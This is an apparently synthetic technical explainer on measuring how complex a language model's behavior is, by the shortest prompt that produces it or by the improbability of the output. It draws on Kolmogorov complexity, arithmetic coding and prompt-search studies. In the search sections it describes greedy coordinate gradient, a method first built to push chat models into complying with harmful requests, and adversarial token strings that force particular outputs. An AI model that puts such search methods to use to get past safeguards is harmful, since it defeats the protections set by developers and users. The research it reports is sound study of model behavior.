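# Prompt length as a measure of the complexity of a language model's behavior

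## Measuring the complexity of a behavior relative to a model

The complexity of a behavior relative to a language model is the amount of information someone must add to the trained model before it shows that behavior. A model trained on a large part of the public web needs only the three words "Translate into French" to turn an English sentence into French. Translating Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands in West Papua, requires a longer prompt, because so little Kalamang exists in writing that the model learned little of its vocabulary or grammar in training. The Kalamang prompts in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) range from a bare instruction, through parallel example sentences with word-by-word glosses, to the full text of a grammar book.

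The request for French is short because the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, already encode French. Given the same three words, a model with random weights would produce noise. The length of the request therefore depends on both the behavior and the model. A behavior here means a set of acceptable outputs over a range of inputs, with a score for how well a model meets it. The length also depends on the threshold chosen, which is the score at which the behavior counts as present. For example, passable French may take a much shorter prompt than good French.

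The question arises in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers shape a model's goals indirectly, through training, which selects weights that score well, and many different goals could lead to the same scores. If training favors simple solutions among those that score equally well, it matters which behaviors and goals are simple for a model whose weights already hold a lot of information about the world. That ranking may differ from the ranking on a bare computer. "Do what the user would approve of" would need an immense program if users and approval had to be defined from nothing, but a pretrained model may need only one sentence, and the same may be true of "get the highest grade by any means". No measure of complexity can show that training favors simple solutions, so that premise needs separate support. *Operationalising the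 Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) suggests a use that does not depend on the premise, which is to measure how much releasing a model's weights reduces the complexity of reaching an unsafe capability.

### How a language model reads and writes text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a vocabulary fixed before training. Given the sequence so far, it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) introduces the idea with the fragment "The capital of Germany is", after which a good model puts most of the probability on "Berlin". A decoding program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until a special token marks the end. The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability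 given the tokens before it.

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, whereas the usual alternative, sampling, draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding is convenient for measurement because it makes the model deterministic, so a given prompt either produces a given text or does not. However, it can miss the most likely text overall. Suppose a model gives A probability 0.6 and B probability 0.4 as the first token, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text with probability 0.18, although the text that starts with B has probability 0.36.

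Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights to raise the probability of each actual next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text, so a user who wants an answer has to write an input that the answer would naturally continue. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a template for judging grammar in which the sentence is followed by "Question: Is this sentence grammatically correct?" and then "Answer:", which makes "Yes" or "No" the likely next token. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further on a smaller body of selected material, such as instructions paired with good responses, so that the model follows plain requests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, had 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 37.5 billion unique tokens of post-training,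 a ratio of about 200 to 1. Despite the smaller scale of post-training, the pretrained and post-trained versions are different reference points, and a behavior that takes a long input with one may take a short input with the other.

Three kinds of input can steer a model while its weights stay frozen. A text prompt is a sequence of ordinary tokens, usually an instruction, placed before the input. A demonstration is a worked example of the behavior placed in the prompt, such as a Kalamang sentence with its English translation. In-context learning is the change that demonstrations cause in the model's behavior. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors placed where token embeddings would go. An embedding is the vector, typically several thousand numbers long, that the model first converts each token into. The vectors in a soft prompt need not match any token. Researchers find them using gradient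 descent, the method of repeated small corrections that also trains the weights.

Counts of tokens, soft-prompt vectors and demonstrations are not directly comparable. A token from SmolLM3's vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. A soft-prompt vector for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights has 4,096 coordinates, which occupy 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A demonstration can be a line or a page long. Any comparison therefore has to measure these inputs in bits, using a theory of description length that predates language models.

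### Kolmogorov complexity

Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived independently in the 1960s at the idea of measuring an object by its shortest description. Fix a universal machine U, meaning one that can run any program, such as an interpreter for a general-purpose programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

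K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, start with a string of 10,000 ones. A loop can print it, and apart from a fixed amount of code the program needs only the number 10,000, which fits in 14 bits. The digits of π look random, but a short program generates them too. A sequence of coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as itself, as a counting argument shows. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one in 2^k of the 2^n strings of length n can have a complexity below n−k. For example, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

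The conditional form lets the program read some other string y at no charge:

K(x | y) = min { length of p : U(p, y) = x }

Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, explains conditional complexity, K(x | y), through the example of sending a text x to a friend who already has a similar text y, so that you can send less. If y is a model's weights and x is a behavior, K(x | y) is the amount of information still needed to specify the behavior given the weights. Prompting complexity and task complexity both adapt this idea. Prompting complexity is the length of the shortest plausible text prompt that makes a fixed model produce a text or behavior. Task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task, with or without a model.

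A program that isn't given y for free can include a description of y, so K(x) exceeds K(x | y) by at most K(y) plus a small overhead. If y is the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that bound is 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. A behavior may take only a few dozen bits to specify given the trained model, but gigabytes without it.

Both definitions mention a particular machine, and a different machine gives different lengths. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c, the same for every string x, such that

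|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Grünwald and Vitányi use a compiler to prove that the shortest programs for a string x in two languages, such as Java and LISP, differ in length by at most a constant that does not depend on x. A Java compiler written in LISP, followed by the shortest Java program that prints x, is a LISP program that prints x. The shortest LISP program for x is therefore longer than the shortest Java program by at most the length of the compiler, which is the same for every x. Exchanging the two languages gives the bound in the other direction.

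The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it matters a great deal for prompts, since a compiler can easily take up more bits than a ten-token prompt, which carries at most 170. Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory inherently asymptotic and say that an isolated exact value of K means little. Anyone who claims that a behavior has a complexity of 60 bits therefore needs to name the machine. Vergara-Browne and colleagues choose a Python interpreter and count all its libraries as part of the machine. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, replaces the universal machine with the language model itself. This brings the measure close to practice but loses one guarantee. A program on a universal machine can ignore useless side information, so K(x | y) never exceeds K(x) by more than a constant. With a language model, a misleading prompt can make a text far less likely than it would be with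 no prompt at all.

No algorithm computes K(x) for every x. Shen proves this with a version of the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be defined in twelve words or fewer" defines that number in twelve words. Suppose some program did compute K. A second program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above one million bits. It would consist of the first program's code, a short loop and the number one million, which fits in 20 bits. If the second program were 50,000 bits long, it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If it were too long for this contradiction, a large enough number in place of the million would restore it.

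K(x) can still be approximated from above by running all short programs for a limited time, recording the length of the shortest one that prints x, then raising the limit and repeating. The recorded length never increases and eventually reaches K(x), but we can't tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running. A search for short programs or prompts likewise gives an upper bound, since the shortest one that works can be no longer than the one found. Lower bounds are much harder to prove. Chaitin showed that a formal theory that proves only true statements can prove "K(x) is greater than n" only for n below some constant. Shen roughly estimates that this constant is under 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and machine. A million coin tosses will almost certainly give a string with complexity above 100,000, but neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove this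 about that string.

### Probability as code length

Language models offer a more tractable quantity because they assign probabilities, which can be converted into lengths. An event of probability p takes about −log2 p bits to encode, so a fair coin toss takes one bit and an event with one chance in 1,024 takes ten. This follows from the limited supply of short codewords. Only 2^n binary strings have length n, so an n-bit codeword uses a share of 2^−n of the available code space, and the most efficient code gives each message a share equal to its probability. By Shannon's source coding theorem, no code does better on average.

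This notion of information differs from Kolmogorov's. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains that Shannon's theory measures the information in an outcome relative to a chosen probability distribution, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is a property of an individual string and needs no distribution. The two approximately agree in the special case where the distribution comes from running a universal machine with random bits as its program. K(x) is then close to −log2 of the probability that the machine prints x, so simpler strings are more probable.

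Arithmetic coding turns a model's probabilities into a code of nearly the ideal length. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into pieces, one for each possible first token, with a width equal to that token's probability. It keeps the piece for the text's first token, divides that piece in proportion to the probabilities of the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final piece equals the probability of the whole text. The encoder then outputs a short binary string that identifies an interval inside that piece.

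*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) uses an alphabet of three symbols, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose these probabilities hold at every step and the text is AB. The encoder first keeps A's interval, from 0 to 0.5, and then B's part of it, from 0.25 to 0.40. The width of this final interval is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the ideal code length is −log2 0.15 = 2.74 bits. Three bits are enough in practice, because the binary string 010 represents the interval from 0.25 to 0.375, which lies inside the final interval. A decoder with the same probabilities can recover the text because 0.25 falls in A's interval and then in B's part of it. If a prompt raises the probability of each of the two symbols to 0.9 at its own step, the text has probability 0.81 and an ideal code length of 0.30 bits. The prompt therefore makes AB 5.4 times as likely and shortens its ideal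 code by 2.4 bits.

For a real text, the ideal code length in bits is the sum of −log2 p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. Twenty tokens take about 3 bits in total if each has probability 0.9, and about 339 bits if every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 is equally likely. Rounding adds little, and Pass proves that the shortest binary string that forces a model to output a given text is less than 2 bits longer than −log2 of that text's probability.

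*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that pretraining minimizes this same sum over the training text, so a model trained to predict is also trained to compress. In the paper's experiments, the compressed size depended heavily on whether it included the model's weights. With arithmetic coding, the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia data to 8.9 percent of its size, compared with 32.3 percent for the standard compressor gzip. Including the weights raised Llama 2's figure to 1,408.9 percent.

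The number of bits a prompt saves on an output differs from the number of bits in the prompt. Pass observes that a one-token trigger, which carries at most 17 bits in a vocabulary the size of SmolLM3's, can cut the code length of a long output by hundreds of bits.

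## Defining complexity by the shortest prompt or by the improbability of the output

A text can count as simple for a model either because a short prompt produces it or because the model is fairly likely to produce it by chance. These two definitions of complexity give similar results for random strings but very different ones for a behavior that covers many inputs.

### The shortest prompt

Cosma (2026), in *Prompting Complexity*, uses the length of the prompt. The definition applies to an instruction-tuned model, meaning one that post-training has taught to follow requests. Let f stand for the model together with its tokenizer, chat template and decoding rule. The prompting complexity of a text t is then

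Ψ_f(t) = min { length of p : p is a plausible text and f(p) = t }

Cosma assumes deterministic decoding, so anything the prompt leaves out has to come from f. In one example, Alice has a language model expand a few rough notes into a long, polished email, and Bob answers in the same way. Since both have the model, the useful information is in the notes, and Ψ is the length of the shortest note that would have produced the email.

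An exact match is a strict demand, because one changed comma makes a different text. A relaxed version accepts any output within a distance ε of the target, where d is some chosen measure of distance between texts:

Ψ^ε_f,d(t) = min { length of p : p is a plausible text and d(f(p), t) ≤ ε }

Cosma calls this "soft prompting complexity", although the prompts are ordinary text rather than soft prompts. A larger ε can lower the complexity but never raise it. The choice of d matters as much as the choice of ε, because a paraphrase can be within ε of the original under a distance based on meaning but not under one based on spelling. Cosma also defines a distance between two texts by comparing their shortest relaxed prompts.

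The behavioral version replaces the target text with a set B of outputs that meet a specification:

Ψ_f(B) = min { length of p : p is a plausible text and f(p) is in B }

The set B might contain every program that sorts a list correctly. The complexity of B equals that of its simplest member, so a loose specification can be much simpler than a particular text a user has in mind.

The word "plausible" restricts prompts to text that a person could read. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, had earlier defined a similar measure without that restriction. They divide the length of a target text by the length of the shortest token sequence that produces it under greedy decoding, and treat a ratio above one as evidence that the model has memorized the text. They found by search that adding the fragments "Iron imper"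 to a request for a famous quote made a Llama 2 chat model return one particular quotation. Cosma excludes such strings to keep the measure close to what people write. The restriction can only raise the complexity of a text, and it makes the result depend on how one tests for plausibility.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, prompting complexity is computable. A model with a finite context window accepts only finitely many prompts, so a program could run the model on all of them in order of length and stop at the first one that works. In practice, this search is infeasible beyond a few tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token prompts, and testing a billion per second would take about 10^30 years.

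A cleverer search may not help in every case. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that it is NP-complete to decide whether some prompt within a given length limit makes a transformer, the standard type of language model, produce a required output. This holds even for a single input and output under greedy decoding. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. The proof uses transformers specially built to encode logical formulas, so it doesn't show how hard the search is for any particular trained model.

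Cosma's measure has no invariance theorem, because the compiler argument behind that theorem doesn't carry over to language models. The argument would need a prefix that makes model f respond to every prompt exactly as model g does. Such a prefix may not exist, since a language model has fixed weights and a limited context window. Suppose that g has memorized a 5,000-token speech that never appeared in f's training data. The speech's title may be enough to make g produce it, while f may need most of the speech written out in the prompt, and a longer speech would widen the gap. One of the models may also have no working prompt for a text. Prompting complexity therefore depends on both the text and the model, and a new chat template can change it even if the weights stay the same.

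### How many texts can have short prompts

The counting argument for programs applies equally to prompts, since each prompt has one output under deterministic decoding. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^k prompts of length k and V^n possible outputs of length n. The share of n-token outputs that k-token prompts can reach is therefore at most

V^k / V^n = 1 / V^(n−k)

Adding all the prompts shorter than k tokens barely changes the total. With V = 50,000, at most about one output in 50,000 has a prompt at least one token shorter than the output. Among outputs of 100 tokens, fewer than one in 10^422 has a prompt of ten tokens or fewer. This limit applies to every model, however large or well trained. Restricting prompts to plausible text lowers it further.

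Yu and colleagues prove a version of this limit for sampling, where a prompt succeeds if it gives the target at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is one in a thousand, a prompt can succeed for at most a thousand different outputs, because their probabilities can't add up to more than one. The reachable share therefore grows by a factor of at most a thousand, less than the effect of adding one token to the prompt.

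Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, show that a transformer can produce only finitely many different outputs, however long its prompt is. Their proof assumes that rounding errors prevent the model from distinguishing prompts whose overall mix of token vectors is nearly the same. They describe this assumption as non-trivial. For prompts of a fixed length, they need only the fact that computers store numbers with finite precision.

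A counting argument shows that nearly all long texts are complex for a given model, but it doesn't show which ones are exceptions. Texts people care about are more likely to be exceptions, because training has made the model's outputs resemble them. In support of this, Meyer and colleagues found that soft prompts with the same number of vectors could make models reproduce longer passages from books than random strings of tokens.

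### Tokens, raw bits and coded bits

Counting tokens is a simple way to measure a prompt's length, but models divide text differently, and one with a larger vocabulary usually splits the same sentence into fewer tokens. Measuring length in raw bits partly corrects for this. Each token counts as log2 V bits, the most it can carry, where V is the vocabulary size. For V = 50,000, that is 15.6 bits per token, so a ten-token prompt has 156 raw bits.

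Raw bits still give a predictable word the same length as a surprising one. Coded bits, meaning the prompt's code length under a language model, give the predictable word a shorter length. Delétang and colleagues measured a compression rate for Llama 2 on Wikipedia that comes to about 0.7 bits per character. If a token averages four characters, ordinary prose takes about 3 coded bits per token instead of 15.6 raw bits.

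Measuring prompts in coded bits instead of tokens or raw bits can reverse their ranking by length. A clear English instruction of twelve tokens has 187 raw bits but only about 36 coded bits. A meaningless trigger of four tokens has 62 raw bits, but its coded length is 80 bits if each token has a probability of one in a million. A measure in coded bits would therefore not need Cosma's rule against unreadable prompts, since such prompts would already have long codes. However, the result would also depend on which model supplies the code.

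Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to a user's whole side of a dialogue. For messages u_1 to u_n, they define conversational complexity as

CC = K_U(u_1) + K_U(u_2 | h_1) + … + K_U(u_n | h_(n−1))

Here h_i is the full conversation up to turn i, including the model's replies, and K_U is Kolmogorov complexity with the user as the reference machine. Each term represents how hard it would be for that user to produce the next message. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so the researchers estimate each term as the message's code length under a language model. The minimum conversational complexity of an output is the lowest total among all dialogues that lead to it. The model's replies add nothing to the total, so a user who writes "the second option, but shorter" can make a detailed request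 while adding little to it.

### The improbability of the output

Cosma treats the prompt as the program and the model as the machine that runs it. Pass instead makes the prompt part of the machine, and the program is the random input that the model uses for sampling. A computer can sample a text by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and decoding it with arithmetic coding, which gives each possible text z an interval of width P(z | p), its probability given the prompt p. A program for z is a string of binary digits that confines the number to this interval, and K_M(z | p) is the length of the shortest such string.

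A string of m binary digits confines the number to an interval of width 2^−m, which has to fit inside the interval for z. K_M(z | p) is therefore at least −log2 P(z | p). It can be slightly more, because binary strings specify only intervals that start at certain points. Suppose the interval for z runs from 0.3 to 0.8. Its width of 0.5 corresponds to one bit, but one binary digit can specify only the lower or upper half of the range from 0 to 1, and neither fits. Two digits can specify the quarter from 0.5 to 0.75, which does. Pass shows that a usable interval more than a quarter as wide as the target always exists, so the excess is below 2 bits. The simpler quantity −log2 P(z | p) can therefore be used in place of program length.

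The value of a prompt is the number of bits by which it shortens the program:

value(p; z) = −log2 P(z) + log2 P(z | p) = log2 [ P(z | p) / P(z) ]

P(z) is the probability of the text with no added prompt. If a prompt raises the probability from 2^−100 to 2^−20, the prompt's value is 80 bits. For a text of n tokens, the calculation needs n + 1 token probabilities with the prompt and n + 1 without it, because the token that ends the text also counts. This takes far less computation than searching for the shortest prompt, but it only scores a given prompt and provides no way to find a better one.

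The same text can have quite different complexities under greedy decoding and sampling. Suppose that after some short prompt each of the 100 tokens in a text has probability 0.6. Greedy decoding produces the text every time, so the text's prompting complexity is low, but sampling produces it with a probability of only 2^−74. Conversely, if one answer has a probability of 0.49 and another has 0.51, the first takes about one bit under Pass's definition, but greedy decoding will never produce it without a prompt.

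Schwarzschild and colleagues consider this dependence on exact probabilities a weakness, because a developer can rescale a model's output probabilities, and so alter any measure based on them, without changing what greedy decoding produces. A measure that the developer can alter so easily is a poor choice for their purpose, which is to show that a model has memorized copyrighted text. For someone who samples from the model, though, rescaling the probabilities does change its behavior.

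### Charging for thinking

Reasoning models write a series of thinking tokens before they answer, which complicates the calculation. The probability of an answer then depends on what the model happens to think first, and there are far too many possible trains of thought to add up. A hint may also help mainly by saving the model some thinking, without making the final answer any more likely. Pass therefore includes the cost of thinking in the measure. For a sampled train of thought H, the cost of output z is

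C(z | p; H) = min over t of [ −log2 P(z | p, first t tokens of H) + log2 κ(t) ]

In this formula, κ(t) is the total number of tokens used by a run that thinks for t tokens. Minimizing over t finds the best moment to stop thinking and answer. The logarithm comes from a measure that Leonid Levin proposed in 1973. In practical terms, if each attempt uses κ tokens and succeeds with probability g, repeated attempts take κ/g tokens on average to reach a success, and the logarithm of that number is the expression in brackets.

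The complexity of z given p is the median of C over many sampled trains of thought. The prompt's value is the median without the prompt minus the median with it. A value of b bits means that reproducing the output typically takes 2^b times as many tokens without the prompt. Pass uses the median rather than the average because one lucky train of thought in a billion could dominate an average.

Suppose a model needs runs of 1,000 tokens to reach an even chance of the right answer. The total is 1 bit for the probability plus 10.0 bits for the tokens. If a hint reduces the required run to 100 tokens, the total falls to 1 + 6.6 bits. The hint saves 3.3 bits because the run is ten times shorter, even though the final probability is the same.

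Pass illustrates the measure with twelve problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. One problem asks how many birds visit a lake over three days if 300 come on the first day, twice as many on the second, and 200 fewer than that on the third. The answer is 1,300. The prompt was a hint consisting of the first step of the reference solution, which calculates that 600 birds came on the second day. Pass inserted the hint at the start of the model's thinking, after a preliminary test in which it had much less effect as part of the user's message. The model was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion weights, and Pass sampled 64 trains of thought per problem with the hint and 64 without.

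On six of the twelve problems, the hint had a positive value at the median and at the 20th and 80th percentiles. In five of those six, the hint made the correct answer less likely when Pass forced the model to answer without further thinking, plausibly because a model cut off just after "600 birds" tends to answer 600. With some thinking allowed, the model reached a high probability of the right answer sooner with the hint than without it. Under the simple log ratio, these correct hints would have counted as harmful.

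On the other six problems, the effect was harmful, negligible or mixed, and some hints helped at one percentile and hurt at another. A correct step from a human solution may not suit the way the model was going to solve the problem. The result also depended on how Pass weighted the thinking. By default, a generated token counted 32 times as much as a token the model only had to read. When Pass counted the thinking at the lower reading rate, as if it already existed, the value of several hints fell close to zero, which suggests that they had mainly saved time. Other hints kept much of their value and seem to have steered the model toward the answer. The experiment covered twelve problems and one small model, so it can show that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

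### Where the two definitions diverge

The simplest test is a string of 100 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The counting limit implies that almost no such string has a prompt much shorter than itself, so the best available prompt is usually a request to repeat the string, followed by the string. That takes perhaps 105 tokens, or about 1,640 raw bits. Pass's measure gives nearly the same result, since a typical string of this kind has a code length of about 1,560 bits under any model. The string is therefore complex under both definitions, provided that a prompt containing gibberish counts as plausible.

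Schwarzschild and colleagues tested 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens and never found a shorter prompt that produced one. They wanted this result because a test of memorization would be useless if a request to repeat a text counted as proof that the model had memorized it. But the result is weak evidence about how well their search method works. With vocabularies of around 50,000 tokens, there are so many more strings of a given length than shorter prompts that even a perfect search would almost certainly find no shorter prompt for any of 100 random strings.

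Meyer and colleagues trained models to copy random strings of length up to 50 and tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100 percent for short strings and dropped abruptly beyond a length that varied between models. A long enough random string may therefore have no prompt that makes the model output it, although its code length under Pass's definition is finite as long as its probability is above zero.

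The random string also shows that a prompt can have a high value in bits without being useful. A prompt that contains the string and a request to repeat it has a value of about 1,560 bits, but the output is useless. Pass gives a more serious example, in which someone appends a random string to a genuine mathematical proof and supplies a prompt that contains only the random part. The prompt's value includes almost all of the added bits, though the prompt contributes nothing to the proof. Where a checking program exists, Pass proposes treating the checker's verdict as the output, so that the padding no longer adds to the prompt's value.

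"Count from 1 to 1,000" is the opposite case, a short prompt with a very long output. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that such a prompt gives an enormous compression ratio, and they exclude such algorithmic prompts from their definition of memorization. The low result is correct for a measure of complexity, because a short program can print the same numbers. The improbability measure is less stable here, because small differences in token probability add up over a long text even when they never affect greedy decoding. If the output has 2,000 tokens and the prompted model gives each a probability of 0.999, the total is only 3 bits, but at 0.99 it is 29 bits.

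This prompt matters most at the start of the output and at the end, where it sets the stopping point of 1,000. Once the text reads "1, 2, 3, 4", a model is likely to continue the sequence even without the instruction. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues prove that for any given transformer, the prompt's effect on the average code length per token becomes negligible if the answer is long enough compared with the prompt.

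The definitions differ most for behaviors that cover many inputs. "Translate into French" has to work for every English sentence, but its length counts only once, while improbability adds up over the inputs. If the prompt saves 25 bits on each sentence, it saves 25,000 bits on a thousand sentences, so the total reflects the size of the test set more than the complexity of translation. Averaging per sentence removes this problem, but the average measures how unusual a French answer is for an unprompted model, not how much someone must say to get one. For behaviors, prompt length is closer to the intuitive idea of a rule's complexity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition of task complexity also counts a single program for the whole task.

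Cosma's behavioral definition concerns a single output that meets a specification, so applying it to many inputs requires two more choices. One is the score that counts as success. A small increase in that score could greatly increase the measured complexity, judging by a result in *Why is prompting hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies an idealized predictor for sequences from two coins, one with a 20 percent chance of heads and the other with a 70 percent chance, and looks for the prompt that best prepares it for a coin with a 60 percent chance. As the maximum prompt length increases, the best prompt can stay the same for a while and then jump to a much longer one. The share of heads in the best prompts also has no obvious relation to 60 percent.

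The other choice is the set of test inputs. With only a few inputs, a prompt can succeed by listing the answers, and its length then depends on the length of that list. Yu and colleagues prove that the number of test examples must grow in proportion to the prompt's length for the score to carry over to new inputs for every possible model and task. For ten-token prompts and a vocabulary of 50,000, their conservative bound requires about 94,000 examples to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that the score on new inputs is within ten percentage points of the test score. The guarantee holds even if someone chose the prompt after seeing the test examples.

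A longer prompt may not help if the behavior depends closely on the input. Yu and colleagues show that, for any given transformer, a prompt can be so long that the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. A given model may therefore be unable to produce some behaviors, whatever the text prompt.

A reasoning model can compute some of the information that the prompt would otherwise have to supply. For example, a model that has not memorized the first 100 digits of the square root of 7 and cannot calculate them directly needs most of them in the prompt. If the same model is allowed to reason before answering, it might work them out from a fifteen-token request. Its prompting complexity for the digits would then fall by most of their length, although neither the weights nor the output had changed. Any report of a shortest prompt for a reasoning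 model therefore has to state how much reasoning the model was allowed.

Pass's version makes this trade between prompt length and thinking explicit, but it strongly favors thinking. Each doubling of a run's total length in tokens adds one bit, so a run of 1,000 tokens adds about 10 bits and a run of a million adds about 20. A ten-token prompt has 156 raw bits, and a run would have to last 2^156 tokens to add as many. An output that the model can work out with any practical amount of thinking therefore counts as simple under both definitions.

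## Searching for the shortest text prompt

Testing every prompt in order of length is infeasible beyond a few tokens. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) needed one to four minutes on a single graphics processor to test every one-token prompt for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, testing every three-token prompt from a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens would take more than 8,000 years. Researchers therefore use programs that test a tiny, selected share of the prompts.

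When a search program finds no working prompt of a given length, either none exists or the program missed it. The length of the shortest prompt found is therefore only an upper bound on the minimum, and a better program may find a shorter prompt.

### How a search program works

Discrete prompt optimization searches for a prompt by changing whole tokens to bring a model's output closer to a target. Most candidate prompts fail, so the program needs a score to rank them by how close they come to producing the target. The usual score is the code length of the target given the prompt, −log2 P(target | prompt). The search therefore relies on the target's improbability even when the aim is to measure prompt length.

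A common method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which was introduced in 2023 to make chat models comply with harmful requests. It starts with random tokens and computes a gradient, which estimates how the score would change if another token replaced the one at each position. The estimate is rough because a token can't change gradually, so GCG uses it only to shortlist replacements. It then builds a batch of prompts, each with one swap from the shortlist, runs the model on all of them, and keeps the best. It repeats these steps from the new prompt.

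Bhargava and colleagues kept 128 replacements per position and tested 768 prompts per round for 34 rounds. That is about 26,000 tests, a negligible share of all ten-token prompts. The program can also get stuck at a prompt that no single-token change improves, even if changing two tokens together would help. A reported length therefore means little without the number of rounds and starting points.

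### Changing the next token

Bhargava and colleagues used this kind of search to measure how easily a prompt can change a model's next token. They borrowed their terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. Their data consist of pairs of a starting text x and a target output y. The target is reachable with k tokens if some prompt of at most k tokens, placed before x, makes the model output y under greedy decoding. A model is k-ε controllable on the data if

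Pr( y is not reachable from x with at most k tokens ) ≤ ε

For example, if prompts of up to ten tokens work for 97 percent of the pairs, the model is k-ε controllable with k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

The search started with one token and lengthened the prompt only when it failed to find one that worked. For prompts of one to three tokens, the program built the prompt backwards, trying every token in the vocabulary at the front and keeping the best. This tests every one-token prompt, but not every prompt of two or three tokens. The program then ran GCG at lengths of four, six, eight and ten tokens, so a target that needed five tokens would count as needing six.

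The starting texts were Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens. For Falcon-7b, an open model from 2023, the search reached the passage's actual next token in 97.16 percent of 5,000 cases. The share was similar for Llama-7b (98.64 percent) and the much larger Falcon-40b (97.00 percent). When the targets were the 75 tokens to which Falcon-7b gave the highest probability, the search reached at least 89.39 percent of them. When targets were drawn uniformly from the model's full ranking of tokens by probability, it reached 46.43 percent. All these shares are lower bounds, since a better search could only raise them.

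Among the uniformly drawn targets that Bhargava and colleagues reached, less likely tokens did not tend to need longer prompts, as they should have if prompt length measured improbability. The required lengths were spread almost evenly across token ranks, and some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. The initial code length of the actual next token also poorly predicted the prompt length needed. Pass's measure, by contrast, would have ranked the tokens by exactly that code length.

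A plausible explanation is that a prompt can include its target token. Any token takes up one place in a prompt, however unlikely it was to come next, and models tend to repeat tokens they have just read. The finding is incomplete, though, because the search failed on more than half of the uniformly drawn targets. It succeeded much more often on likely tokens than on unlikely ones, so improbability does seem to affect whether ten tokens are enough. Allowing longer prompts might have revealed a relation between rank and length among the unreached targets.

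A single output token is also an unusual thing to measure. It carries at most 16 bits in Falcon's vocabulary, while a ten-token prompt has 160 raw bits, so most of these prompts were longer than their outputs. The experiment shows how easily a prompt can redirect a model for one step, but this may be little evidence of how easily a prompt can make it write a paragraph or follow a rule.

### A lower bound from self-attention

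Bhargava and colleagues also proved a result that gives a minimum number of prompt tokens. It concerns self-attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. At each position, a self-attention layer outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens available there. A prompt adds vectors to this average and reduces the starting text's share of it.

Suppose someone wants a particular output vector at position i. Let r_i be the size of the part of the layer's output that points away from the desired direction when the layer reads only the starting text. The prompt has to cancel this part. No prompt of k tokens can do so if

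r_i > k γ_i, where γ_i = e^α σ_v M / g_i

Here M is the maximum length of a prompt token's vector, and σ_v is the most that the layer can stretch such a vector. The quantity g_i is the total weight that position i gives to the starting text before averaging, and e^α is an upper limit on the weight it can give to one prompt token. For example, if r_i is 3 and γ_i is 0.5, a prompt needs at least six tokens to produce the desired vector.

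The bound kγ_i is proportional to k because each token can add at most the same amount of weight. The prompt's actual contribution levels off, since its share of an average can't exceed one, but the starting text's share also shrinks. Dividing both shares by their common factor leaves the linear condition.

This bound gives no usable minimum for the prompt length of a behavior. It applies to one self-attention layer, whereas a real model stacks dozens, with other nonlinear operations in between. Bhargava and colleagues leave the full model as an open problem. The bound can also be very loose, because e^α assumes that the prompt's vectors line up perfectly with the directions to which the layer responds most strongly. And it concerns an exact output vector, while a prompt only has to make the right token the most likely one, which many different vectors could do.

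### Reproducing whole texts

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether a model had memorized a sentence by searching for the shortest prompt that makes the model output the whole sentence. Their measure, the adversarial compression ratio, is the length of the text divided by the length of that prompt. A 20-token quotation whose shortest prompt is four tokens long has a ratio of 5.

The MiniPrompt program starts with five random tokens and runs GCG for up to 200 steps. If the prompt produces the target exactly, the program tries again with one token fewer. If not, it tries again with five more tokens and raises the step limit by 20 percent, since longer prompts usually take more steps to optimize. Each attempt starts with new random tokens.

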